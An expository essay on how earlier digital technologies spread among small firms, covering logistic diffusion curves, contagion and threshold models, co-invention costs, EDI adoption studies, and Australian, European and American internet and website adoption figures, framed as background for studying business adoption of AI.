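# What the spread of earlier digital technologies among small firms suggests about AI

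## How researchers study the spread of a technology among firms

Economists and sociologists call the spread of a new technology among the people or firms that could use it "diffusion". It is often slow, and its speed varies enormously. According to *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004), a survey of the research, the share of American households with an automatic clothes washer took more than 40 years to rise from one quarter to three quarters, while the share with a video recorder took less than 10. Firms vary as much as households do, and most studies find that large firms adopt new technologies first.

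Since the 1980s, small firms have encountered a series of new digital technologies, such as electronic ordering, websites, business software, online selling and social media. Researchers and statistical offices counted the firms that adopted each one and asked what they did with it. They now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI), and the earlier findings are one of the few things they can compare the answers with. The comparison requires a few terms, one formula and two competing theories, much of which comes from research on American farms.

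### Counting the adopters

The basic measure is the adoption rate, the share of firms in a given population that report using a technology at a given time. The choice of population matters. In European statistics, a small firm has 10 to 49 employees, a medium firm has 50 to 249, and a large firm has 250 or more. These statistics usually leave out micro-firms, which have fewer than 10 employees, although in ordinary speech a "small firm" is any firm with fewer than 50.

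In an invented economy, 100 firms employ 1,000 workers. Ninety are micro-firms with 4 workers each, nine are small firms with 20 each, and one is a large firm with 460. Nine of the micro-firms, three of the small firms and the large firm use a new program. The firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm once, is therefore 13%. But those 13 firms employ 556 of the 1,000 workers, so the employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm by its number of workers, is 56%. A European survey would leave out the micro-firms, which would raise the firm-weighted rate to 4 in 10, or 40%.

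All three figures are correct. The 13% is the share of businesses that use the program, and the 56% is the share of workers whose employer uses it. Fewer than 56% of workers may use the program themselves, because all 460 people at the large firm are counted even if only the accountants open it.

Some studies count establishments (single sites) instead of firms. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) examined internet use at 86,879 American sites with more than 100 employees. Sites of that size account for about two-thirds of the workforce, but the sample contains no small firms.

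An adoption rate also counts a firm that uses a technology once a month the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Researchers call this difference depth of use, meaning how many tasks or functions a firm applies the technology to and how far it changes its work to fit. Forman and colleagues' split between basic internet "participation" and business-changing "enhancement" is a distinction of this kind. An early example is hybrid corn, grown from crossed inbred lines, which yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed and reached farms on a commercial scale in the 1930s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) showed that almost no Iowa farmer planted all their corn acreage with hybrids at the first trial. Most planted a small part of their land with the new seed and added more in later years, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was well above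 the share of land planted with them.

### The S-curve

Plot an adoption rate against time and the usual result is an S lying on its side: a slow start, a fast middle, then a levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches made this shape into a research tool. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same type of curve, the logistic, to the use of hybrid seed in one American state and district after another, so that a few numbers could stand for each place's whole history. The formula is

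ln(p/(K − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the adoption rate at time t, and K is the ceiling at which the rate finally settles. The fraction p/(K − p) is the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that eventually will but have not yet. Its natural logarithm, ln, rises in a straight line over time. The slope of that line, b, measures the speed of the spread, and a sets how early the spread begins.

Suppose b is 0.55 with time in years. The fraction then triples every two years. If the ceiling is 100%, the adoption rate might be 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% at two-year intervals. With a ceiling of 40% and the same speed, it would be 4%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 36%. Griliches gave a rule for interpreting b. Adoption takes four years to rise from 12% to 88% of the ceiling when b is 1.0, and eight years when b is 0.5.

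All three numbers differed from place to place in the corn data. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Adoption then also rose faster in Iowa. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was near 100%, but the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because the more expensive seed was not worth buying for poor land with unreliable yields. A ceiling below 100% therefore does not necessarily mean that farmers are backward. Griliches expected ceilings to change if hybrids or the market for corn improved.

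While p is still small compared with K, the formula reduces to exponential growth at rate b, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. A technology heading for 30% adoption looks just like one heading for 100%. Pooling data can also make adoption look slower than it was. If several groups each adopt quickly but start in different years, their combined curve is long and shallow. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, raised this problem with the corn figures, since American states are arbitrary units and a curve for the whole country would have a lower b than the curves for many of its parts.

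The logistic also shows why the size gap, the difference in adoption between large and small firms, can seem to be closing on one measure and not on another, even when the lag in years is constant. Suppose small firms follow the first of the curves above exactly four years behind large ones. When large firms are at 50%, small firms are at 10%, a gap of 40 percentage points. Two years later the rates are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points, and two years after that they are 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points again. The ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate falls throughout, from 5 to 3 to 1.8. The odds ratio stays constant, because the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) are nine times as high among large firms as among small firms at all three dates.

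### Contact or cost

Griliches used both profit and doubt to explain why the firms that eventually adopt a technology don't all do so at once. Farmers distrusted the new hybrid seed and needed time to convince themselves. Because a big difference in yield is easier to notice than a small one, hybrids should spread fastest where they were most profitable, and broadly they did. But David observes that the 1957 paper offered no theoretical reason for using the logistic curve in particular.

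In 1961, in work on industrial machinery, the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed an explanation for the logistic curve of adoption. He assumed that firms meet at random and that a firm adopts only after contact with one that already has. Adoption is slow at first because few firms can pass on the news, and slow near the end because few are left to hear it. The rate of new adoption is proportional to the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user, and therefore to p(1 − p), where p is the share of firms that have adopted. This rate is highest when half the firms have adopted, and adding up the new adopters over time gives the logistic curve. Biologists use the same equation for epidemics, so this is called the contagion or epidemic model.

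Sociologists had taken a similar approach for longer. Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* became the standard book in that tradition, stressed who talks to whom and five traits of the innovation: its advantage over what came before, its fit with existing habits, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how easily they can see the results. In Frank Bass's 1969 marketing model, mass media bring in the first buyers and word of mouth brings in most of the later ones. Both traditions, like Mansfield's, tend to assume that the innovation is better for everybody from the first day and that adoption depends only on when people find out about it.

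Paul David, an economic historian, doubted this. Hybrid corn did best with chemical fertiliser, which could mean buying tanks, and with more water, which could mean digging a well. It also encouraged weeds. A farmer who switched completely and then lost a harvest needed cash for next year's seed. Not every farm could manage all this, so some well-informed farmers may have been right to refuse hybrid corn.

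David's study of how the mechanical reaper spread in the American Midwest before the Civil War illustrates the alternative. A reaper cost a large fixed sum and saved labour on every acre of grain, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. Farmers with more grain than that bought one, while those with less kept hiring hands, however much they had heard about the machine. The break-even acreage fell as labour became more expensive relative to the reaper and as Cyrus McCormick, its inventor, improved the design, so smaller farms began to buy reapers too.

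David turned this into a general theory in 1969, in a paper that Cabral recalls in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* as becoming famous while it remained unpublished for years. In this threshold model, every firm may be fully informed, and each adopts once its benefit exceeds its cost. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003) later applied this condition to business use of the internet in *How Did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?* As costs fall, adoption becomes worthwhile for firms with smaller and smaller benefits.

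An invented case shows how the two theories arrive at the same curve. A thousand firms could use an invoicing program.

In the first version, the program costs almost nothing and every firm would gain from it, but firms hear about it only from users. Each user would lead 0.55 other firms a year to adopt the program if none of the others already had it.

In the second version, all the firms know about the program from the start. It saves them €1 on every invoice, and its monthly price falls by two-thirds every two years. The firms differ in how many invoices they send each month: 100 of them send at least 900, 250 send at least 300, 500 send at least 100, 750 send at least 33 and 900 send at least 11.

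| Year | Firms using the program | Contact version: new users per year at that moment | Threshold version: monthly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 49 | €900 |
| 2 | 250 | 103 | €300 |
| 4 | 500 | 137 | €100 |
| 6 | 750 | 103 | €33 |
| 8 | 900 | 49 | €11 |

A statistician who sees only the number of users over time cannot tell which version produced it. David proved that, with a suitable spread of firm sizes and a steadily falling threshold, the threshold model gives an exact logistic curve. The curve's speed, b, then equals the rate at which the threshold falls multiplied by a number that is higher the more alike the firms are. On David's account, a steep curve may therefore reflect only rapidly falling prices or similar firms, rather than the very profitable technology that Griliches and Mansfield inferred from it.

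Suppose a government steps in at year 2, when 250 firms use the program. In the contact version, it should write to the other 750. They would all gain from the program but have not heard of it, so a convincing letter could get them all to adopt it at once, and a subsidy would be wasted. In the threshold version, a letter would achieve nothing, because the 750 already know that the program costs €300 and would save them less. A subsidy of €200 a month would double the number of users to 500. But the government would pay it to all 500, half of whom were buying the program anyway, so each added firm would cost the government €400 a month. And if the program costs €300 to supply, each added firm would be using something worth less than its cost.

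David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, argued that slow adoption justifies intervention only where the best time for a firm to adopt differs from the best time for society, for instance because each new user makes a network more valuable to the others. Otherwise, faster adoption is not necessarily better. David also complained that governments equated diffusion policy with information campaigns modelled on the American farm advisory service, when taxes, interest rates, schooling and patent law also affect the threshold for adoption. David and Stoneman (1985), in *Subsidisation vs Information Provision as Instruments of Technology Policy*, combined learning and differences between adopters in a single model and found that the effects of both subsidies and information provision depend heavily on the degree of competition among suppliers. A supplier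 with market power can respond to a publicly funded information campaign by raising its prices.

In the threshold model, firms also choose between adopting now and adopting later. Suppose a machine costs €10,000, the firm borrows at 5%, and it expects the price to fall by €2,000 within the year. Waiting a year saves €500 in interest and €2,000 on the price. Unless the machine would earn at least €2,500 in that year, the firm does better to wait, even if the purchase would eventually pay for itself several times over. Uncertainty is another reason to wait when the cost is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it. Sunk costs also explain why firms seldom abandon a technology once they have it. Less cash is at stake with management practices, and Hall notes that waves of adoption followed by waves of disuse are more common there.

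The order of adoption and prices both help to tell the theories apart in practice, though neither is decisive. In the simplest contact model, the early users are just the firms that happened to meet another user, while in the threshold model they are the firms with the most to gain, like the big grain farms. But a large firm may also have more contacts and more staff whose job is to watch for new methods. Information is also a cost. In 26 projects that moved manufacturing technology to new sites, the economist David Teece found that passing on and absorbing the know-how took 19% of the total budget on average. Most real cases probably contain some of each theory. It is useful to know what would change the minds of any group of non-users, but the S-curve alone cannot show this.

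### Fitting the technology to the firm

Farmers could buy hybrid corn as a finished product because seed companies and public experiment stations had developed strains suited to each region. A business that buys a computer, by contrast, must do much of the work of adapting it to its own needs.

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is expensive to invent, cheap to copy and useful in many places, but only after someone adapts it to each one. Electric power is the standard historical example. Factories took about 40 years to switch fully because, to benefit, owners had to redesign the plant's layout and reassign work, which they often put off until they built a new plant.

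Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call the user's share of the work of adapting a technology co-invention, to distinguish it from the original invention. For a shop or a workshop, it might mean cleaning up the customer list, changing how orders pass from the counter to the store room, and deciding who checks them. The outcome is uncertain, and Bresnahan and Greenstein warn that co-invention can become the bottleneck while the technology itself advances quickly. It can also cost far more than the purchase price. Hall reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of a new networked computer system was about ten times the cost of the hardware.

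Co-invention costs more for some uses than for others. When the problem is the same everywhere, as with email, one solution serves millions of users and each pays very little. Forman and colleagues expect co-invention to be expensive when a firm's needs are specific to it and technically or organisationally complicated.

Much of this cost is fixed, meaning that it depends little on how many people the firm employs. Somebody has to learn the system, choose the settings and rewrite the procedure once, whether 5 people will follow it or 200. Suppose the work costs €20,000 and the result saves €400 per worker per year. A firm with 200 workers recovers its money in three months, while a firm with 5 workers needs ten years. If owners insist on getting their money back within two years, the firm needs at least 25 workers. This minimum is the same kind of threshold as David's, measured in employees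 instead of acres.

Most of the evidence suggests that fixed costs favour adoption by large firms, though not in every case. David cites work by Stephen Davies on British industry, in which new processes spread more slowly where the typical firm produced on a smaller scale. But small American steelmakers replaced their open-hearth furnaces with the newer basic oxygen type sooner than large ones did. Hall suggests more generally that large firms may lag because a dominant firm feels less pressure to cut its costs.

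In the example, the software is already free, and the whole €20,000 is the cost of adaptation. Cutting that cost to €4,000 would make adoption worthwhile for smaller firms, lowering the break-even size from 25 workers to 5. Making the software better known, or more powerful in ways that save no extra time, would leave the break-even size unchanged.

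## Electronic ordering and the first models of small-firm adoption, 1985 to 1995

Around 1990, large American retailers and carmakers were pressing their suppliers to adopt electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one firm's software sends a document, such as an order or an invoice, straight to another's in an agreed format. *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SME's* (van Heck and Ribbers, 1999) describes an ideal sequence in which the buyer's system sends an order as an electronic message, the supplier's system reads it, and the goods go out without anyone retyping anything. Most firms sent these messages over private networks that worked like paid electronic post offices.

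A buyer gains little from EDI while many of its suppliers still use paper, because it must keep its clerks and paper forms for them and also pay for the electronic system. Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995) explain in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* that the full savings come only when nearly all suppliers have joined, and that small suppliers were reluctant to join.

EDI was still rare in the late 1990s. Van Heck and Ribbers give figures of about 25,000 Dutch companies out of a potential 400,000, or 6%, and 100,000 American companies out of a potential 1.9 million, or 5%. *The Nature and Structure of Impediments to EDI Adoption and Integration* (Khazanchi 1999) cites an American estimate for 1995 of about 80,000 users among the 5 to 6 million companies with revenue above $1 million, or less than 2%. The two American counts of users are similar, so most of the difference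 between the American percentages comes from which companies are counted as potential users.

### Seven suppliers in British Columbia

In the summer of 1993, Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter interviewed managers at seven firms with fewer than 200 employees that sold to the government of British Columbia. The government planned to move its purchasing to EDI by 1996, and these firms were among the suppliers it wanted to adopt it. The researchers tried to include small suppliers that already had EDI, but only two of the seven did.

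Most earlier research on EDI concerned large organisations. From that research, and from studies of computing in small businesses, Iacovou and colleagues drew three factors that might explain what a small firm would do:

- **Perceived benefits** are the gains that managers expect. Direct benefits are savings on paper, labour and errors. Indirect benefits include better customer service, closer relationships with trading partners and access to new markets.
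- **Organisational readiness** is the money and technical skill that the firm has available.
- **External pressure** comes from competitors and, above all, from trading partners. A large buyer can recommend EDI, promise a reward such as a discount, or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

Iacovou and colleagues also distinguished adoption from integration. A firm has adopted EDI once it can send and receive the messages. It has integrated EDI once it has connected the messages to its own systems for orders, invoices and payments and changed its procedures to fit, which is a form of co-invention. Citing earlier work by Bouchard, they put the cost of a basic EDI connection as low as a few hundred dollars, for software on a stand-alone personal computer. Integration could cost more than $10,000. With the cheap version, someone prints each incoming order and handles it by hand, so the firm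 gets little more than it would from a fax machine.

Iacovou and colleagues expected all three factors to encourage adoption, but only benefits and readiness to encourage integration. The threshold model may explain why. Suppose a supplier earns $5,000 a year from a customer who insists on EDI. Spending a few hundred dollars to connect is then worthwhile even if EDI saves the supplier nothing. But the customer does not care whether the supplier's staff retype the orders, so the $10,000 for integration is worthwhile only if the supplier's own savings cover it, however hard the customer pushes.

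| Business | Employees | Had EDI | Saw large benefits | Ready | Depended on government sales | Willing to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and print production | 12 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Office furniture | 105 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresh food wholesale | 110 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning chemicals | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commercial printing | 175 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
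| Waste recycling | 6 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering | 1, plus 3 part-time | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the five firms without EDI, only the three that depended on sales to the government were willing to join, even though they lacked money or skills and the other two were well equipped. The engineering firm had annual sales of $250,000, two personal computers and no fax machine, but the government was its largest client and the owner hoped for a major new contract. The manager of the video company, which made less than 8% of its sales to the government, expected EDI to be "a pain in the neck to implement" and to cost more than it saved. He also feared that it would help smaller rivals win government work on price.

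All five planned to print the messages and process them by hand if they joined. The model predicts this shallow adoption, but the evidence consists of managers' plans for a government system that was not yet running.

The two firms that actually had EDI fit the prediction less well. The furniture retailer adopted it under pressure from the supplier of 60% of its stock, and integrated it so thoroughly that its salespeople's room layouts turned into orders automatically. The supplier installed and maintained the system and trained the staff. The chemicals manufacturer started its EDI project without outside pressure, but had not yet connected it to its other systems. Iacovou and colleagues concluded that a buyer who wants more than a token connection should help to pay for it, citing the retailer Sears, which offered its suppliers training and $3,000 worth of software.

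### Larger tests, different answers

Van Heck and Ribbers tested the model on 137 Dutch firms with fewer than 100 employees, in interviews between November 1997 and February 1998. Among the 83 that did not use EDI, all three factors were associated with a stronger intention to adopt it. Perceived benefits alone accounted for 50% of the variation in intentions, readiness for 17% and pressure for less than 9%. Among the 54 users, however, pressure accounted for 41% of the variation in a combined score for adoption and integration, benefits for 8% and readiness for almost none.

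Van Heck and Ribbers concluded that small firms adopt EDI because their main customers or suppliers force them to, but their data are less clear. When they sorted the 54 users into the categories of the original model, only 8 fell into the groups under high pressure, and 24 had the profile of firms that, under the model, should not have adopted EDI. Another 20 firms had the profile of enthusiastic pioneers but did not use it. Also, all 54 users had already adopted EDI, so differences in their scores probably reflect how far they had taken it, which pressure was not supposed to affect.

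The Dutch users with more integrated systems did not report greater benefits either. Van Heck and Ribbers suggest that the gains may have gone to the large trading partner.

In *Determinants of Small Business EDI Adoption*, Chau and Hui (2001) studied ValuNet, a program that Hong Kong trading companies used to send import and export declarations to the government. Of the 627 firms in their sample, all with 100 employees or fewer, 38% had adopted it. This is not Hong Kong's adoption rate, because Chau and Hui sent questionnaires to 1,000 customers of the service and 2,000 potential customers. Users would have made up about a third of the sample even if they were very rare in the city.

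Firms were more likely to be users if they had earlier experience with EDI, expected direct savings, thought well of the vendor's support and saw the costs as low. Indirect benefits, such as a competitive advantage, made no measurable difference. Contrary to expectation, users reported less influence from business partners than non-users did. One explanation Chau and Hui offer is that the users had signed up when few firms in their trade had EDI, so nobody pushed them. ValuNet also connected firms to the government rather than to customers who could take their business elsewhere.

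Chau and Hui's statistical model correctly classified 76% of the firms as adopters or non-adopters, compared with the 53% they calculated would be expected by chance. Guessing that no firm had adopted would have been right for 62%, so the model's seven factors improved on that guess by about 14 percentage points.

The government's role was also hard to establish. Chau and Hui found that it had no significant effect, but Kuan and Chau (2001), in *A perception-based model for EDI adoption in small businesses*, found that adopters among 575 small Hong Kong firms felt more pressure from the government than non-adopters did and, like the ValuNet users, less from their industry.

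Two of the researchers behind the original model tested it again with Paul Chwelos, by surveying members of the Purchasing Managers Association of Canada. They sent out 544 questionnaires and received 320 usable replies. *The Adoption and Impact of Electronic Data Interchange* (Chwelos, Benbasat and Dexter, 1997) reported early results that linked adoption strongly to benefits and pressure, and less to readiness. *Research Report: Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model* (Chwelos, Benbasat and Dexter, 2001), apparently the final analysis of the same survey, found that all three factors predicted the intention to adopt, but that pressure and readiness were considerably more important than benefits. The survey is weak evidence about small firms because it sampled senior purchasing managers, a post that very small firms seldom have.

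### Owners, staff and the depth of use

Researchers who moved on to other technologies needed a more general scheme, and many chose the technology-organisation-environment framework. It sorts the influences on a firm's decision into three groups: the technology and what it offers, the organisation's size and resources, and the environment of competitors, partners and government. Perceived benefits, readiness and external pressure fall into these groups respectively. TheorizeIt's *Technology-organization-environment framework*, an entry in an online catalogue of theories, traces the framework to a 1990 book chapter by DePietro, Wiarda and Fleischer, although researchers often credit the book's editors, Tornatzky and Fleischer. The *Technology-Organization-Environment Meta-Review and Construct Analysis* (2023) counts more than 80 published empirical studies that apply it.

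The framework is a useful checklist for designing a questionnaire. But it has no mechanism like those in the contact and threshold models, and nobody could use it to estimate how many more firms would adopt if the price halved. Nearly any finding about adoption fits it, because nearly any influence belongs to one of the three groups.

Other researchers looked at the person in charge, who in a small firm is often the owner. *CEO characteristics, organizational characteristics and information technology adoption in small businesses* (Thong and Yap, 1995) surveyed 166 small businesses and found that firms were more likely to adopt information technology if the chief executive was innovative, viewed it favourably and knew something about it. *Executive decisions about adoption of information technology in small business* (Harrison, Mykytyn and Riemenschneider, 1997) applied a theory from psychology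 to executives' decisions in 162 small businesses. The theory explains a decision by the person's attitude, other people's expectations and the person's belief that they can carry it out.

*An Integrated Model of Information Systems Adoption in Small Businesses* (Thong, 1999) then separated the decision to adopt from the extent of adoption, again using a sample of 166 firms. The chief executive's knowledge and innovativeness helped explain whether a firm adopted information systems, but not how extensively it adopted them, which depended mainly on the firm's size and its employees' knowledge. Competition had no direct effect. An enthusiastic owner can buy a system quickly, but the staff have to make it work, and a larger firm can spread the cost of adapting it over more people.

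Firms that had EDI often made little use of it. Khazanchi surveyed 353 Kentucky firms that could trade by EDI, and 86 replied, nearly half of them with fewer than 100 employees. About two-thirds of respondents exchanged fewer than ten messages a day, and about a fifth of respondents exchanged less than one. At those volumes, it is hard to justify linking EDI to a firm's other software to avoid retyping. If retyping a message costs a dollar, a firm with one message per working day would save about $250 a year and would need 40 years to recover a $10,000 integration cost. A firm with ten messages a day would need four years.

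The Kentucky firms rated 31 possible obstacles. They most often rated connecting EDI to their existing systems as extremely serious, with 26% doing so. When Khazanchi asked them to name their three biggest obstacles, they mentioned a shortage of managers' time most often. The owner of one small firm wrote to him that it had spent two years and hundreds of hours quoting for federal contracts through EDI without winning any business, and that closing the firm would be better than two more years of it. Some larger buyers also made limited use of EDI. *Adoption factors and electronic data interchange use* (1997), a survey of retailers, found that few of them used it for anything except purchase orders and invoices.

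### The trouble with asking once

Nearly all these researchers questioned each firm only once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In British Columbia, the two users of EDI talked about new markets and changed relationships with other firms, while the five non-users talked about saving time and paper. Firms may adopt EDI when they understand its wider benefits, or they may learn about those benefits by using it. Iacovou and colleagues acknowledged this problem. Chau and Hui asked users to recall their views when they signed up, and included only users who had subscribed for less than a year to limit errors of memory. But they were still comparing users' memories with non-users' current opinions.

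Another weakness is that the Dutch non-users and the Canadian purchasing managers described what they meant to do, and the researchers did not check later whether they did it. In the Dutch interviews, the same manager usually rated both the benefits of EDI and the firm's intention to adopt it in one conversation. A manager who likes the idea will tend to rate both highly, so the 50% figure may partly measure general enthusiasm. The benefits that users reported have a similar defect, because managers who have spent money on a system have a reason to think well of it. Chau and Hui at least did not rely on firms' own word about adoption. They took the list of users from the vendor's records and required each to have made at least one electronic declaration in the previous three months.

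The samples also came largely from organisations with an interest in EDI. The Dutch national EDI body supplied the names for van Heck and Ribbers, and 39% of the firms in their sample used EDI, compared with 6% of potential users nationwide. The vendor of ValuNet supplied the names in Hong Kong, where only 22% of the firms replied. Researchers can use such samples to compare users with non-users, but not to estimate how common EDI was.

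Surveys that followed the same non-users for several years would have helped with most of these problems. Iacovou and colleagues called for such surveys in 1995, and Chau and Hui were still recommending them in 2001. Repeated surveys would also have captured falling prices. A survey at one date records firms' decisions at one set of prices, so it gives almost no evidence of how fast adoption would spread or what share of firms would eventually adopt.

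Some findings still recur in surveys with different questions and samples. Both Hong Kong surveys associated adoption with expected direct savings and low perceived costs, and *Adoption of Electronic Data Interchange in Small-and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, which covers 644 firms, also lists direct benefits and cost among the critical factors. Neither Hong Kong survey found the same association for indirect benefits, so promoters who emphasize strategic advantage to small firms are probably making the wrong case. The Kentucky survey and Thong's results also support the distinction between having a system and using it deeply, although the Dutch firms did not report the extra benefits expected from integration.

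The evidence on pressure is more mixed, but the British Columbia interviews show how one important customer can make a connection worthwhile for a firm that expects little else from it. This depends on the customer needing its suppliers to use the same technology. A firm could use the internet without waiting for a particular trading partner. When Teo, Tan and Wong (1997) studied 188 companies' decisions about the internet in *A Contingency Model of Internet Adoption in Singapore*, they found that the technology and the organisation played a significant role and the environment did not.

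## Internet access and websites, 1995 to 2010

Once commercial providers opened the internet to ordinary businesses in the mid-1990s, a firm with a computer and a telephone line could email anyone else who was online and put up a website where new customers could read about it. Statistical offices counted both internet access and websites, and found that within about ten years most firms were online, but a large share of the small ones still had no website.

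### Fast access and slow websites in Australia

Australia has one of the longest official records of businesses going online, and it includes micro-firms. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Measures of a Knowledge-based Economy and Society, Australia, 2003* (2004), the share of businesses with internet access rose from 29% in June 1998 to 69% in June 2001. The share with a web presence, which then meant a website, a home page or space on another organisation's site, rose from 6% to 22%.

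Growth in both internet access and web presence then nearly stopped, with access at 71% and web presence at 23% in June 2003. Computer use had also been flat since 2001, at 83 or 84%. It would be odd for three technologies at such different levels to reach their ceilings together. It seems more likely that the pauses had a common cause, perhaps the slump in technology spending after the dot-com crash, or were just noise in a sample survey. But a researcher who fitted Griliches's curve to the web figures up to 2003 would have put the ceiling at about 24%, and concluded that three-quarters of Australian businesses would never have a site.

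Later figures support this. In the Bureau's *Business Use of IT*, the share of firms with a web presence rises again every year after 2003 and reaches 30% in 2006. The Bureau's *Summary of IT Use and Innovation in Australian Business, 2008-09* (2010) gives 42% for June 2009, and the 2010-11 edition (2012) gives 43% for two years later. The edition published in 2018 gives 51% for June 2017. The table below combines these releases. Its largest firms are those with at least 100 workers in 2003 and at least 200 in later years.

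| June | Internet access, all firms | Web presence, all firms | Web presence, 0–4 workers | Web presence, largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 29% | 6% | | |
| 2000 | 56% | 16% | | |
| 2001 | 69% | 22% | | |
| 2002 | 72% | 24% | | |
| 2003 | 71% | 23% | 15% | 80% |
| 2004 | 74% | 25% | | |
| 2005 | 77% | 27% | | |
| 2006 | 81% | 30% | 22% | 94% |
| 2008 | 87% | 36% | | |
| 2009 | 90% | 42% | 31% | 95% |
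| 2010 | 90% | 40% | | |
| 2011 | 91% | 43% | 33% | 97% |
| 2015 | 95% | 49% | | |
| 2017 | 95% | 51% | | |

The plateau lasted about two years, but web presence grew slowly afterwards. It took eleven years to rise from 30% to 51%, whereas internet access had risen from 29% to 69% in three years.

Changes in method do not explain the rise. The Bureau moved the questions to a different survey in 2005–06 and judged that this made no significant difference to the main figures. It later stopped counting firms that appeared only in an online directory. It also stopped counting firms whose only presence was on social media, according to its *Summary of IT Use and Innovation in Australian Business, 2012-13* (2014). Both exclusions would lower the rate. The apparent fall in 2010 reflects which businesses were counted. For that year, the 2009-10 edition (2011) gives a rate of 42.3% for 717,000 businesses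 and 40.0% for a wider population of 776,000.

The ceiling moved partly because connections improved. In 2003–04 only 42% of the Australian businesses that used the internet had broadband, and by 2008–09 the figure was 98%. Customers were also going online, which can make a website worthwhile even if the firm and the site stay the same. Suppose 1,000 households near a plumber look for one each year. A website costs the plumber €1,000 a year in fees and time, 2% of the households that search online hire the plumber through it, and each job earns €100. If 100 households search online, the site brings in two jobs and loses €800. If 500 do, it brings in ten jobs and breaks even. The plumber would be right to refuse a website in the first case and to reconsider as more households searched online. Griliches had expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to move in the same way.

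Small firms caught up much more in internet access than in web presence. Between 2006 and 2011, the gap in internet access between firms with fewer than five workers and those with 200 or more halved, from 22 percentage points to 11. The gap in web presence fell from 73 points to 64. Large firms went from being 4.4 times as likely as the smallest to have a web presence to 2.9 times as likely, but the odds ratio rose from about 58 to about 73. The odds ratio is fragile here because it depends on the 3% of large firms that still had no web presence, roughly 100 businesses in Australia.

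The smallest firms also dominate the Australian average. The Bureau warns in *Business Use of Information Technology, 2007-08* (2009) that businesses with fewer than five workers make up just under two-thirds of the total. For 2001, the Bureau published a second set of figures, covering only businesses with ten or more employees, for comparison with other countries. In that set, 47% of businesses had a web presence and 86% had internet access, compared with 22% and 69% in the first set.

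### The European Union in 2005

European statistics cover only firms with ten or more employees, so their rates are higher. *The internet and other computer networks and their use by European enterprises* (Reis, 2006) reports that in early 2005, across the 25 EU member states except France, 90% of small firms, 98% of medium ones and 99% of large ones had internet access, while 57%, 79% and 90% had websites. Statistics Canada's *Information and Communication Technology Use* (2004) describes a similar split in Canada between 1999 and 2002, with small firms having closed the gap in computers, email and internet use.

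In Europe, a firm's country mattered as well as its size, and perhaps more. In Sweden 83% of small firms (those with 10 to 49 employees) had a website, compared with 24% in Latvia. Small Swedish firms were more likely to have one than large firms in Spain (79%), Portugal (75%) or Latvia (65%). Fixed costs alone cannot explain this, because a firm with 20 workers has as many people to spread them over in Sweden as in Latvia. Internet access does not fully explain it either, since 89% of small firms in Spain were online but only 40% had a website. Differences in customer expectations, industry mix and the local supply of web designers could all have played a part, but Reis's figures do not separate them.

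Reis placed the member states on an S-curve by their adoption rates and concluded that website adoption was still in the fast middle stretch in all of them, even Sweden and Denmark. This assumes that adoption would level off near 100%, which rates from a single year cannot establish.

The assumption held in Austria, at least. In 2005, 70% of Austrian firms had a website, and by 2025 the share was 92% (Statistics Austria, 2025). But European statistics of this kind usually omit micro-firms, and Australia's firms without websites were concentrated in that group.

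### City and country in the United States

Forecasters in the 1990s disagreed about which places would gain from the internet. The question matters for small firms because the answer depends on who can manage without outside help. Forman and colleagues tested the competing predictions with data from Harte Hanks, a market research company that interviewed businesses about their computing and sold the answers to technology vendors. The median establishment in their sample of 86,879 had 174 employees.

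By the end of 2000, more than 88% of these establishments used the internet for participation, which covers email, browsing and passive document sharing. Only 12.6% used it for enhancement, such as taking orders from trading partners online. The gap suggests that starting to use the internet cost much less than using it well.

Forman and colleagues count plain web pages and online advertising as participation, so having a website does not by itself qualify as enhancement. They also describe participation as "table stakes", the minimum for doing business at all. That may have been accurate for an establishment with 174 employees, but most Australian businesses with four workers had no web page for at least another decade.

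Forman and colleagues write the forecasters' two positions as versions of the threshold model, using the net benefit of adoption, NB:

NB(x, z) = B(x, z) − C(x, z) > 0

Here B is the benefit, C is the cost, x is the location's size and density, and z describes the industry. Under the "global village" theory, net benefit (NB) falls as x rises. Remote firms gain most from cheap communication, because distance had hurt them most and they had few alternatives, such as private data lines. Under the "urban density" theory, NB rises with x because adoption costs less in cities, which have more technicians and consultants, better networks, and other firms to learn from.

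Forman and colleagues expected the benefit of having consultants in the same city to depend on how a firm used the internet. Consultants would help little with email. They would help much more with enhancement, the use of internet technology to improve business processes, because the firm has to adapt the technology to its own operations (co-invention).

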